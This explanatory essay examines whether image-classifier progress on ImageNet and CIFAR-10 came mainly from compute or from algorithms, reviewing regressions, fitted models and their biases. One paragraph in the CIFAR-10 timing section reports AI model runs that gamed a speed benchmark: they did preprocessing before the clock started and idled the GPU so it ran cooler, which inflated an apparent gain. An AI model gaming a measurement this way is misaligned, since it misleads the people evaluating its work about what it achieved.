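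The result also depends on the accuracy target. Jordan's 2024 programs needed 3.6 × 10^14 operations for 94% and 7.2 × 10^15 for 96%, twenty times as many. *cifar10-airbench* describes Jordan's later version, in which the 94% program needs about a fifth fewer operations than before and the 96% program less than half as many. Progress was much faster at the harder target, at least over this short period, and a series that tracks only the 94% target does not show this.

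The 16-month pace didn't last after 2019 on CIFAR-10, but it is unclear whether it lasted on ImageNet. Few people compete on CIFAR-10 speed, and a network that trains in two seconds has little in common with the large ones that researchers wanted to improve in those years. Fast training recipes for ImageNet continued to appear, and Fulcrum mentions several, but there is no common list from which to measure a trend and compare it with the earlier one.

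The CIFAR-10 work includes the step-by-step tests that Hernandez and Brown lacked. Jordan started with an ordinary network that needed 45 epochs to reach 94%, and added one feature at a time. Setting the first layer's weights in advance to remove the correlation between neighbouring pixels reduced the training time to 21 epochs. Initializing the other layers to pass their input through unchanged reduced it to 18, and four smaller changes reduced it to 9.9. He then removed each feature from the finished program. Without the pass-through initialization, training took 12.8 epochs, 2.9 more than with it, so the feature saved about three epochs whether he added it early or late. But three epochs are 14% of 21 and 23% of 12.8, so the percentage saving still depends on the order in which the features are added.

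Timing records also depend on what the clock covers. Jordan's rules allow a program to average its guesses over several shifted and mirrored copies of each test image, and without this his 94% program scores 93.2%. Fulcrum asked three AI models to improve on the existing records and gave each run a budget of 100 million tokens (units of text). Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, appeared to beat the Hiverge program by 22%, but the gain fell to 7.6% after Fulcrum removed changes that improved only the measured time. One run prepared its altered training images before the clock started and left the GPU idle for a minute beforehand so that it would run cooler. The remaining gain came mainly from progressive resizing, which DAWNBench entrants had used on ImageNet in 2018 but earlier CIFAR-10 record-setters had not adopted.

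## Regressing error on training compute

Hernandez and Brown held accuracy fixed and measured how much the compute needed to reach it fell. The argument that accuracy improved mostly because researchers used more compute starts from published results, in which networks that use more computation tend to make fewer errors. Thompson, Greenewald, Lee and Manso make the main statistical argument in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They collected results from 1,058 papers on five tasks, including image classification and translation, and concluded that progress in all five relied strongly on increases in computing power.

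### The ImageNet regression

Thompson and colleagues found 127 papers describing 166 networks for ImageNet. Most papers gave too little detail to work out the computation, and the main regression uses 51 networks. For each network, they recorded the error rate and the number of operations in a single pass. Where a paper gave only the number of parameters, they estimated the operations from that.

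This count ignores images and epochs, so two copies of a network have the same compute value in the regression even if one trained on ten times as many images for three times as long. Thompson and colleagues also had a measure that covers the whole run, hardware burden, which is the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the running time. They had it for only 13 of the ImageNet networks in their regressions.

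A regression finds the line that passes closest to a set of points. With logarithms on both axes, the fitted line for the 51 networks is

log10(error) = −0.51 − 0.11 × log10(operations per pass, relative to AlexNet)

A tenfold increase in operations goes with a 22% fall in error, since 10^−0.11 is about 0.78. Thompson and colleagues express this as computation growing with the ninth power of performance (1 ÷ 0.11 is about 9), defined as one divided by the error rate. Halving the error would take about 500 times the operations. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9, so the factor could be from about 130 to 15,000.

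Operations per pass explain 43% of the variance in the logarithm of error among 51 networks. Some of that variance is between large and small networks of the same year, so the 43% is not the share of progress since 2012 that came from compute.

Thompson and colleagues compare the ninth power with a rough theoretical minimum. Statistical error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times the data. Modern networks usually have more parameters than training examples, so the parameters must also grow fourfold. Training computation is proportional to parameters times examples, so halving the error takes sixteen times the computation, which is a fourth-power relationship. They take the large gap between the fourth and ninth powers as a sign that much better methods may exist.

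Thompson and colleagues use a simulated prediction problem, in which only 10 of 1,000 variables matter, to show that flexible models need more data and computation. A model restricted to those ten needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, and a model with all 1,000 needed 1,500. Adding a penalty for each variable used cut this to 175 observations but reduced computation by much less. They think neural networks behave like the penalised model. The simulation uses linear regression, so it supports the argument only by analogy.

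### Projected costs

Thompson and colleagues then extended the fitted curves to error rates that nobody had reached. The table shows their power-law projections for ImageNet, rounded to powers of ten as in the paper.

| Top-1 error | Operations | Emissions (pounds of CO2) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (the record at the time) | 10^23 | 10^6 | $1 million |
| 5% | 10^28 | 10^10 | $100 billion |
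| 1% | 10^37 | 10^20 | $10^20 |

They gave these figures to show how much more efficient hardware and methods would have to become, and did not expect anyone to pay such sums.

The $100 billion figure seems to depend on the smaller of the two samples. Cutting error from 11.5% to 5% improves performance 2.3-fold. The table has compute rising 100,000-fold for that improvement, which matches the exponent of about 14 that Thompson and colleagues got from hardware burden and 13 networks. With the larger sample's exponent of 9, compute would rise about 1,800-fold, and the same starting cost would give a total of about $2 billion.

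The choice of curve matters even more. Thompson and colleagues also fitted an exponential curve, which describes the past data about as well but puts the cost of 5% error at $10^19, a hundred million times the other curve's estimate. Neither curve accounts for the mislabelled images in ImageNet, which may make 1% error unattainable at any price.

Progress towards the 5% target had been modest by 2022. ViT-e, the most accurate network in Erdil and Besiroglu's comparison, had an error of about 9%, less than halfway from the old record of 11.5% to the target. On Thompson and colleagues' fits, cutting error from 11.5% to 9% would take between 9 and 31 times the compute of the old record. That reduction is too small to show whether the curve holds down to 5%.

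The cost and emissions figures drew more criticism. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, quote a popular version of the projection, in which one training run would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, traced the problem to a 2019 University of Massachusetts study from which Thompson and colleagues took their conversions from operations to dollars and carbon. That study put the emissions of one Google architecture search at 284 tonnes, but the true figure was 3.2. It assumed older chips in an average data centre, which accounts for a factor of 5, and overestimated the computation by a factor of 18.7.

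Thompson and colleagues also wrote that the Evolved Transformer, a translation network, took more than 2 million GPU hours and millions of dollars to run. Those figures were estimates for the search that found the design. Training the medium-sized version takes 120 hours on a Google chip and costs $40, according to Patterson and colleagues.

Neither correction changes the exponent, and only the factor of 5 affects the ImageNet projection's emissions column, at least for a company with data centres like Google's. The factor of 18.7 concerns the size of one search, not the conversion of operations into carbon.

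Patterson and colleagues have a better argument against pricing future runs on current hardware. They estimate that the energy needed to train a translation network to a fixed quality fell 83-fold between 2017 and 2021. Better network designs contributed a factor of 4.2, better chips 13.7, and more efficient data centres 1.4. Part of this was a one-off gain, because the 2017 baseline was a graphics chip running in an ordinary data centre. Still, a projection that leaves out improvements this large can't be used to forecast cost.

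### Growth in the largest training runs

Supporters of the compute view also point to how much compute people chose to use. The 300,000-fold rise that OpenAI found between 2012 and 2018 is a doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law would have given only about a sixfold rise over the same period. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who did the analysis, attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

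The history of image classifiers is similar. AlexNet trained on two GPUs in less than a week. In 2017, ResNeXt-101 took more than ten days on eight GPUs. Two years later, NoisyStudent, which held the record error rate of 11.5%, took six days on about 1,000 of Google's chips.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports slower growth than OpenAI did, based on 123 well-known systems compared with OpenAI's 15. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. The researchers put 16 very large systems, beginning with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, on a separate trend that doubled about every 10 months. A single line from the ordinary runs of 2012 to the giant ones of 2017 is steeper than either trend, which would explain OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months. The researchers sorted the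 systems into the two groups partly by intuition and say they are not confident in the distinction.

Over five years, a doubling time of 3.4 months multiplies compute about 200,000-fold, and one of 5.7 months about 1,500-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that compute for the largest runs grows by a factor of four to five each year, doubling every five to six months, which is close to the 5.7-month figure.

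All of these series measure compute, which is an input. They cover Go programs and language models as well as image classifiers, and they show that people thought more compute was worth paying for. They don't show how much the added compute improved accuracy.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues for the compute view, concluding from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation eventually perform best, by a large margin. In his account, researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress stalls, and eventually someone does better with a simpler method and much more computation. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where deep networks have replaced early methods that looked for edges or simple geometric shapes, or used hand-designed features.

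The 2012 contest fits this account well, since AlexNet beat hand-designed features with a network that learned its own. But Sutton compares kinds of methods, and his essay doesn't claim that the methods of 2012 would have done as well as those of 2019 given the same compute. The general methods he praises are themselves inventions. He also relies on computation becoming cheaper, while most of the growth that OpenAI measured came from spending more.

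*Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024) tries to check Sutton's essay against 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. It reports significant trends towards general-purpose learning methods and greater use of computation. These trends confirm that the field moved in the direction Sutton describes, but not that the move caused the gains in accuracy.

### Compute and the calendar

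Compute and methods improved over the same years, so a regression on compute alone may include the effect of better methods in its estimate for compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in compute cuts error by 20%, every year of better methods cuts it by 10%, and compute rises tenfold every two years. Error would then fall by about 35% every two years, and the regression would attribute the whole drop to compute.

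| Year | Compute | Published error | Error if only compute had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2014 | 10 | 25.9% | 32.0% |
| 2016 | 100 | 16.8% | 25.6% |
| 2018 | 1,000 | 10.9% | 20.5% |

A regression of published error on compute fits these four points perfectly. It explains 100% of the variance, and it makes a tenfold increase in compute look as if it cuts error by 35%. The true figure is 20%. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and its size follows a simple rule:

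fitted slope = true compute slope + (year slope × years per tenfold increase in compute)

In logarithms, the fitted slope in the example is −0.097 + (−0.046 × 2), or about −0.19, which is twice the true slope of −0.097. On the fitted slope, halving the error would take 40 times the compute. On the true slope, it would take about 1,300 times without any further improvement in methods. Leaving out the year therefore overstates the effect of compute and understates how much more would be needed for future gains from compute alone.

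Adding the year to the regression would not help with these four networks, because compute and year rise together too closely to separate their effects. A network that breaks the pattern would help, such as a small 2018 design that uses only as much compute as the 2012 network. In the example, its error would be 21.3%, and the whole improvement from 40% would be due to methods.

The real record contains such networks, and Thompson and colleagues added the year as a check. Error fell by about 9% a year at a fixed number of operations. Adding the year left the slope on operations at −0.11 and raised the share of variance explained from 43% to 55%. By the rule above, the slope can stay the same only if operations and year were nearly uncorrelated in the sample. Given the rounding of the published figures, networks with ten times the operations were at most about four months newer on average.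 Omitted-variable bias is therefore only a small concern for this regression, though it can be serious in principle.

The year had a large effect separate from that of compute. Thompson and colleagues calculate that three years of better methods had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, so efficiency doubled about every 11 months. Hernandez and Brown had found a doubling every 16 months, so the best-known statistical case for the importance of compute implies faster progress in methods than their estimate does. The fitted line also suggests that methods improved, since it puts a network with AlexNet's number of operations at 31% error, ten points below the 41% of a single AlexNet network.

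However, the regression may overstate the effect of the year. Operations per pass don't include the number of epochs or images, so the longer, larger training runs of later years could have lowered error without any better method, and the regression would attribute that improvement to the year. Erdil and Besiroglu, who extended the same data, tried to avoid this by including total training compute, the number of images and the year in one model.

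### What an older method would have done

Even a regression free of this bias would not show that an older network could have matched a newer one by using more compute, because each point is a different network, trained at the scale its designers chose. Suppose the 2012 design in the invented example could never get below 30% error, however much compute it had. The four published networks would have the same scores, so the regression line would be the same. A reader who used that line to predict the 2012 design's error with 1,000 times the compute would get 10.9%, which is at least 19 points too low.

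This problem is made worse because researchers tend to use large amounts of compute on designs that have already improved with size, so the high-compute end of the line contains few designs that don't. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that early networks might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to match recent ones. Some features may be necessary at any scale, as batch normalisation seemed to be for Hernandez and Brown's ShuffleNet.

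### Methods that needed the compute

Defenders of the compute view can accept this and reply that many of the new methods were useful only because compute had grown. Erdil and Besiroglu, who credit the point to Paul Christiano, compare this with ordinary algorithms. Some improvements help at any problem size, while others have an overhead that makes them worthwhile only on large problems. If one program takes N² steps and another takes 100 × N, the first is faster below N = 100 and the second is faster above it. Someone with a slow computer who solves only problems of size 10 is right to ignore the second program, and its later success is due as much to faster computers as to the person who wrote it.

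OpenAI describes compute and algorithmic advances as often complementary. For example, adding more chips to a training run brought diminishing returns until about 2016, when methods that could use very large batches of images, or try many designs at once, let researchers make use of more chips. These methods would have been of little use to a team with two GPUs. Thompson and colleagues suggest that finding better methods may also take more compute, in which case some of the improvement that their regression attributes to the year is due to compute.

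Many important ideas came from small experiments. OpenAI estimates that the dropout paper's training run used less than half as much compute as AlexNet, and that the run for Adam, now a standard training algorithm, used less than an eighth. The Transformer, the design behind later image networks such as ViT-e, needed about 16 times AlexNet's compute in 2017, when the largest runs used many thousands of times as much as AlexNet. These counts leave out failed attempts, and an idea discovered with little compute may still need a large run before it becomes useful. Still, they suggest that the growth of the largest runs did not make these ideas possible.

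The methods that Hernandez and Brown measured were useful without more compute. EfficientNet-b0 matched AlexNet with one forty-fourth of the operations, so a team with 2012 hardware would have benefited from it. By contrast, the Vision Transformer didn't help when Karpathy shrank it to the scale of 1989. A regression with separate terms for compute and year can't capture this difference, because it assumes that a year's progress cuts error by the same percentage at every scale.

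## Splitting the gains with a fitted model

A single equation can separate the effects of compute, images and time if published networks vary enough in all three. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted such an equation to their 124 networks, using each network's date as a proxy for the quality of its methods. Anything other than compute and images that improves over time therefore counts as algorithmic progress.

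### The equation

The predicted top-1 accuracy is the product of two fractions:

accuracy = S(C) × S(D)

S is the logistic function, S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. C is effective compute and D is effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. With the fitted coefficients, they are

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute ÷ AlexNet's compute)

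D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images ÷ AlexNet's images)

For a 2012 network with AlexNet's compute and images, the year terms and the logarithms are all zero. S(0.889) is 0.709 and S(1.783) is 0.856, so the predicted accuracy is their product, 60.7%. That falls between the 59.3% of a single AlexNet and the 63.3% of the seven-network average.

Because the two fractions multiply, each limits how much the other can raise accuracy. With AlexNet's images and unlimited compute, S(C) approaches 1 and accuracy approaches 85.6% with 2012 methods or 87.6% with 2021 methods, and going higher requires more images.

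When accuracy is high, the error is roughly the sum of two parts, one that shrinks with more compute and one that shrinks with more training images. Erdil and Besiroglu chose this form because it resembles the scaling laws that other researchers had fitted to controlled experiments on language models. Ten times the compute cuts the first part by about 30%, and a year of better methods cuts it by about 15%. Ten times the images cuts the second part by about 13%, and a year of better methods cuts it by only 2%.

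Published scores scatter around the prediction. The fitted scatter is about 2.7 percentage points at AlexNet's accuracy and 1.8 points at 80%.

| Coefficient | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in C | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
| Year, in C | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| Compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| Constant in D | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
| Year, in D | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
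| Images | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

Erdil and Besiroglu computed the intervals by bootstrapping, fitting the equation to each of 100 samples drawn from their data with repeats allowed. They label the intervals 95% in their table but 90% in their text. With only 100 samples, the endpoints of either kind depend on a few extreme fits.

The estimates also depend on priors, which are assumptions about plausible values made before looking at the data. All the priors here centre on zero, so a coefficient moves away from zero only as far as the data justify. The variance is 1 for the two constants and 0.09 for the coefficients on year, compute and images. The paper's text calls the priors on the constants tighter, but the printed formula makes them looser. Erdil and Besiroglu chose these widths by leaving out one network at a time, predicting its score from the others, and keeping the widths that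 predicted best.

They needed priors mainly to estimate the effect of adding more images. Without priors, about 5% of the bootstrap samples gave unrealistic values for this effect. When the data provide little information, the estimate depends partly on the prior, which pulls it towards zero, so it is more likely to understate the effect of images than to exaggerate it.

### Sharing out the credit

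Suppose a network is built three years after AlexNet, with the same images and ten times the compute. C rises to 1.72 and D to 1.84, and the predicted accuracy goes from 60.7% to 73.2%. The share of the 12.5-point gain attributed to methods depends on which input changes first.

| | Methods first | Compute first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| After the first change | 68.8% | 66.4% |
| After both changes | 73.2% | 73.2% |
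| Credit to methods | 8.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Credit to compute | 4.4 points | 5.8 points |

Averaged over the two orders, methods contribute 7.4 points and compute 5.1, or 59% and 41% of the gain. These averages are Shapley values, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a joint profit among partners. Each partner receives the average of what it adds over every order in which the partners could join. With three inputs there are six orders. The shares always add up to the whole gain, and two inputs that have the same effect in every combination get equal shares. Erdil and Besiroglu chose Shapley values because they are the only rule with all of these properties and a few similar ones.

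In some fields researchers can make the swaps. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a study in which Thorsten Koch and colleagues ran new optimisation software on old computers and old software on new ones. The computers had become about 20 times faster, and the software had improved about ninefold on one class of problem and 50-fold on another. For image classifiers, the intermediate steps are predictions. The 66.4% in the table is a prediction from the equation for the methods of 2012 with ten times the compute, made without training such a network.

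Averaging can also hide the harm a method does on a small budget. In the earlier invented case of a method that works only at scale, compute was credited with either 4 or 32 points and the method with either 26 or −2, but the Shapley values are 18 and 12.

### The published shares

Erdil and Besiroglu applied the procedure to eleven pairs of well-known networks. The later networks in these pairs, BiT-L and two Vision Transformers (ViT-H/14 and ViT-e), used much larger image collections than ImageNet-1k. These are six of the pairs.

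| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | no change |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | no change |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

ResNet-50 came about three years after AlexNet, was trained on the same images and uses five times as many operations per image, so the first pair is close to the worked example and has similar shares. Over all eleven pairs, algorithms account for 25% to 71% of the gain, compute for about 30% to 50%, and data for up to 28%. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary for Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) round the overall result to 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data, which is close to the split for the full step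 from AlexNet to the Vision Transformers.

The published table wrongly gives error reductions of 23.7 and 24.0 points for the first two pairs; its other rows imply about 13.8 and 17.6. This mistake should not affect the shares, which come from the equation's predictions. Measuring the gains in log-odds, a scale without a ceiling at 100%, changes the shares by less than three points.

Algorithms matter most in the early pairs, and compute and data matter more later. This shift is not evidence that algorithmic progress slowed, because the equation assumes the same amount every year. The algorithms' share therefore depends on how much time separates two networks and how fast compute and data grew in that time. For example, researchers turned to far larger image collections in the short interval between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L. If two networks appeared at the same time with the same compute and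 images, the equation predicts the same accuracy for both, however different their designs, and any real difference between them becomes part of the scatter.

The tables give a single figure for each share, without a range. In the worked example, the share credited to methods is 25% if the coefficient on the year in C takes the lowest value in its interval and 66% if it takes the highest, with the other coefficients held fixed. These are not proper limits, because the other coefficients would shift too, but they suggest that "roughly equal" is about as precise as the result can be.

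Most of the algorithms' share comes from methods that make better use of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu split the share into a compute-augmenting part, from the year term in C, and a data-augmenting part, from the year term in D. The first is four to eleven times as large as the second. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, for example, they account for 59.7% and 5.2% of the total gain.

This finding is weaker than the ratios suggest. The interval for the year coefficient in D runs from below zero to more than half the year coefficient in C. Over half of the networks trained on the same 1.28 million images, so the data contain little evidence about how methods help a network learn from more or fewer images, and the prior pulls the uncertain coefficient towards zero. It is safer to conclude that better methods clearly saved compute, and that the fit doesn't show whether they also saved images.

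### From the coefficients to nine months

In the equation for C, doubling the compute raises C by 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, and a year of better methods raises it by 0.159. Better methods therefore add as much as a doubling of compute every 0.107 ÷ 0.159 = 0.67 years, a doubling time of 8.1 months.

The published figure of nine months is the average over the bootstrap samples, 8.95 months. It is longer than 8.1 months because the distribution has a long tail of slow rates. The interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months.

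| Doubling time | Gain per year | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55 months | 10x | 1.4 billion |
| 8.95 months | 2.5x | 4,300 |
| 25.4 months | 1.4x | 19 |

Erdil and Besiroglu also write that algorithms expand effective compute by 100.96% a year. This is a logarithmic rate, so it corresponds to a 2.7-fold annual increase rather than a doubling.

Hernandez and Brown's 16 months lies well within the interval, so the data aren't enough to tell which result is closer to the truth. Erdil and Besiroglu still expect the true halving time to be shorter than 16 months. One reason is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, and their estimates of the halving time at a fixed accuracy get shorter as that accuracy rises.

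Their other reason is that Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with recent software. The old networks therefore benefited from faster libraries for GPU arithmetic, and the comparison would have missed those improvements. But a faster library performs the same number of operations in less time, so it could affect the estimate only through how Erdil and Besiroglu measured compute.

They used both of the methods shown earlier for AlexNet to estimate training compute. A faster library shortens the training run, which lowers an estimate based on training time and chip speed but doesn't change a count based on the network's layout. Their description of the data suggests that they mostly counted from the layout, so libraries probably explain little of the gap between nine and 16 months.

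### What else the year picks up

The year term covers better designs, better training recipes, and the experience researchers gained from working on one test for years. The equation counts images but does not measure their quality, so cleaner or better chosen pretraining images also look like better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may explain most of the gains in language models that people usually credit to algorithms.

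Some of the progress may be specific to ImageNet. In the comments on a LessWrong copy of the summary, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an author said that methods can adapt to the test in ways that don't carry over to other images, which he called "overlearning". He cited an experiment in which training networks to resist deliberately misleading images lowered their ImageNet scores but made them better at other classification tasks after some further training. If researchers learn to fit ImageNet more closely with the same compute and images, the improvement shows up as algorithmic progress in the fitted model.

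The same author wrote that ImageNet-1k is "just a bad benchmark". He and his co-author used it because better tests were too new to have results for older networks. He acknowledged that their equation allows 100% accuracy, although wrong labels probably limit it to one or two points less. He thought this mattered little for estimating progress over the past decade, but said he would not trust the equation far outside the data it was fitted to.

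### How well the data fix the answer

As with the earlier regression, the model can estimate separate coefficients for compute and year only because networks from the same year used very different amounts of compute. In the forum discussion, one of the authors judged this variation large enough to estimate the main effect of each.

Even with 124 networks, the fit is fragile. The fitting program searches for the coefficients that make the observed scores most probable, but it can settle on several quite different sets that fit almost equally well. In 2% to 5% of the bootstrap samples, depending on the version of the equation, it settled on one of the alternatives, and the standard errors became enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore warn against assuming that the errors follow a bell curve.

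The constant yearly rate is an assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu considered estimating a separate level of efficiency for each year, but they had too few networks, most of them from the later years, so the results would have been too noisy. They say their results do not show that the pace of innovation was constant. The nine-month figure is best understood as an average weighted towards the years with the most networks.

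Random errors in the compute figures also bias the result. They make the compute coefficient look smaller than it is, and the year term picks up some of the difference because compute grew over time. If the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, and networks from the same year typically differ in compute by a factor of ten, the compute coefficient would be about 8% too small. Correcting it would lengthen the doubling time by a month or two, which is small compared with the published interval.

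Erdil and Besiroglu took at most three of the best networks from each paper and excluded designs found by architecture search. They also excluded later re-implementations of older networks, because they found the reported scores unreliable and suspected that newer software had helped. That exclusion leaves few old designs trained with newer recipes in the data, and those cases would help most in separating the effect of the recipe from that of the design.

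### Progress that depends on scale

Like the earlier regression, the fitted equation assumes that a year of better methods helps equally at every scale, here by multiplying effective compute by about 2.8 on the point estimates. This makes methods and compute substitutes, since 2.8 times the compute could always replace a year of progress. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that researchers often confuse the extra compute that old methods would need to match new ones with the compute that new methods would save in matching old ones. The equation assumes the two are equal, but they may differ widely.

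A reader in the forum discussion proposed comparing a 2020 network with a large compute budget, a 2021 network with a medium budget and a 2022 network with a small one, with each budget the same multiple of the next. If the middle network beats both of the others for some multiple, compute and methods work better together than either does alone. One of the authors replied that the data could not settle this. Their equation assumes that the two are substitutes, which they had not inferred from the data. Researchers nearly always combine up-to-date methods with an ordinary amount of compute, and for such combinations an equation with some complementarity makes almost the same predictions as one without it. He advised against using their equation for unusual combinations.

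He also thought the published results could make progress look more dependent on compute and data than it is. Techniques for large networks often do worse than older ones when researchers shrink the networks, and few people work on making small networks train well.

The best evidence on the issue comes from language models. Erdil and Besiroglu, with Anson Ho and others, later fitted a similar equation to language models, which implied that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by adding and removing individual techniques in small networks. Their combined changes, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain at an easy target. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, an overestimate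 like the one from multiplying the gains of Hernandez and Brown's five techniques.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute at the easy target and 29 times less at a harder one, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to about 77 times less at 2017 compute levels. They conclude that most of the measured progress since 2012 may come from a few methods whose benefits grew as researchers spent more on compute. A fit that includes only a yearly trend would attribute that growth to the passage of time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists their estimated rates as 1.5-fold a year for small language models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

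The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the LSTM runs used under 10^17, but the conclusions extrapolate to 10^23. Epoch AI notes that how much the gains depend on scale may change over that range.

The ImageNet record also includes a switch to Transformers, but nobody has run the same experiments for it. If the Vision Transformer's advantage over convolutional networks grows with compute and images, the equation averages a small gain at small scale with a large one at large scale. The nine-month estimate would then overstate progress for a group with two GPUs and understate it for one with thousands. Whether it was too fast or too slow for the whole data set would depend on which networks are included.

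### When researchers choose compute to suit their methods

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a different problem that applies even if methods help equally at every scale. A yearly trend does not account for some groups having better methods than others in the same year. Researchers usually see how well a method works in small experiments before deciding how much compute to give it.

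If the groups with the best methods also train the largest networks, compute looks more effective than it is. This is omitted-variable bias again, with hidden quality as the missing variable. Matching a year of progress then seems to take less extra compute than it does, so the measured rate of progress is too low. If groups with better methods use less compute because they feel less need for it, the measured rate is too high.

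Whitfill estimated the size of the effect by simulation, using the dates and data sizes from the language-model study and an invented true rate of 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between hidden quality and data size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much quality varies between groups, which he had to assume.

For language models, limited evidence suggests that the fitted model overestimates the rate of progress. Controlled experiments, which keep the methods fixed while the data grow, give a data exponent of about 0.37, but the fit to published models gave about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is the yearly effect divided by this exponent, the true rate could be about a ninth of the estimate. Whitfill calls this a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Epoch AI nonetheless describes it as potentially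 "quite a devastating rebuttal" of the language-model estimate.

Designers of image classifiers have made both kinds of choice. Those behind MobileNet and ShuffleNet put clever methods into networks with very little compute, which would make the measured rate too high. Google and others gave their largest budgets to designs that had already scaled well, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody has measured the net effect, which would require training the same designs at many sizes.

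### Compute as a source of better methods

One participant in the forum discussion argued from the results that a ban on ever larger training runs would at most double the time to advanced AI, since better methods had contributed about as much as compute and would keep coming. Another replied that the equation is not a causal model of research, because better methods come from large numbers of experiments, which use compute. On this view, the compute in a network's final run is only a lower bound on the compute that the progress required, and algorithmic progress would stall if compute stopped growing.

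The first participant answered that the experiments behind better methods are mostly small, so a ban on the largest runs would not affect them. A third thought that large experiments probably matter to some extent, and that even small ones use a great deal of compute by ordinary standards. Both sides can accept the published shares, which break down the improvement from one network to another but don't show how researchers found the methods. Given the reply, though, the 45% for algorithms can't be read as the share of progress that would have happened without growth in compute.

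An author of the fit advised against using a rate of around one doubling a year to forecast the arrival of more general AI. He expected slower progress there, partly because ImageNet researchers can quickly test ideas directly on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which forecasts advanced AI, nevertheless takes its baseline rate of algorithmic progress from this study. That rate is 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5-fold) a year, or a doubling every nine months.

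## Matching old accuracy and reaching new accuracy

Better image classification methods can reduce the compute needed to reach an accuracy already achieved, which is catch-up efficiency, and raise the best accuracy achieved, which is frontier advance. The 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured is only catch-up efficiency, because they fixed the target at AlexNet's accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated their nine-month doubling time by fitting an equation to published networks at many levels of accuracy.

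### Two curves that cross

In an invented example, an old method scores 60% with one unit of training compute and a new method scores 50%. Each tenfold increase in compute halves a method's distance from its ceiling, which is 80% for the old method and 90% for the new one. The old method is more accurate until 10 units, where both score 70%. Beyond that, the new method is more accurate, and its lead grows with compute.

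To measure catch-up efficiency, one compares the compute that each method needs to reach a chosen accuracy. The last column assumes that the new method appeared two years after the old one.

| Target accuracy | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 2.6 | 0.4x | none, the need rose |
| 70% | 10 | 10 | 1x | none |
| 75% | 100 | 26 | 3.8x | 12 months |
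| 78% | 2,100 | 55 | 38x | 4.6 months |
| 79% | 21,000 | 73 | 290x | 2.9 months |
| 80% | out of reach | 100 | infinite | undefined |

All six rows describe the same two methods, so any single reported gain depends on the row chosen. At accuracies above the old method's maximum, the gain has no finite value.

Frontier advance is the difference in accuracy between the two curves at the same compute, and it is always finite. The new method is 10 points worse at 1 unit of compute, 5 points better at 100 units and 7.5 points better at 1,000. The difference never exceeds 10 points.

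How much a group gains from the new method depends on its budget. A group with 10 units gains nothing. A group with 50 units improves from 73.8% to 77.7%, just above the old record of 77.5%, which was held by a group with 1,000 units. The larger group improves to 85%. Matching the old record now takes about one twenty-first of the budget it once did, but the larger group's lead over the 50-unit group has nearly doubled, from 3.7 points to 7.3.

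Gundlach and colleagues define a gain as a function f of the old method's compute. If the old method uses compute C, the new method matches its accuracy with C ÷ f(C). A single multiplier gives f at one value of C, and it describes the whole comparison only if f is constant. They leave f undefined where the old method has stopped improving.

### Accurate networks that were costly to train

Some networks surpassed AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet but needed more compute than AlexNet to match its score. VGG-11 needed 38% more. Wide ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with broader layers, needed 16% more. It matched AlexNet's score in 7 epochs, compared with AlexNet's 90, but used 15 times as many operations per image.

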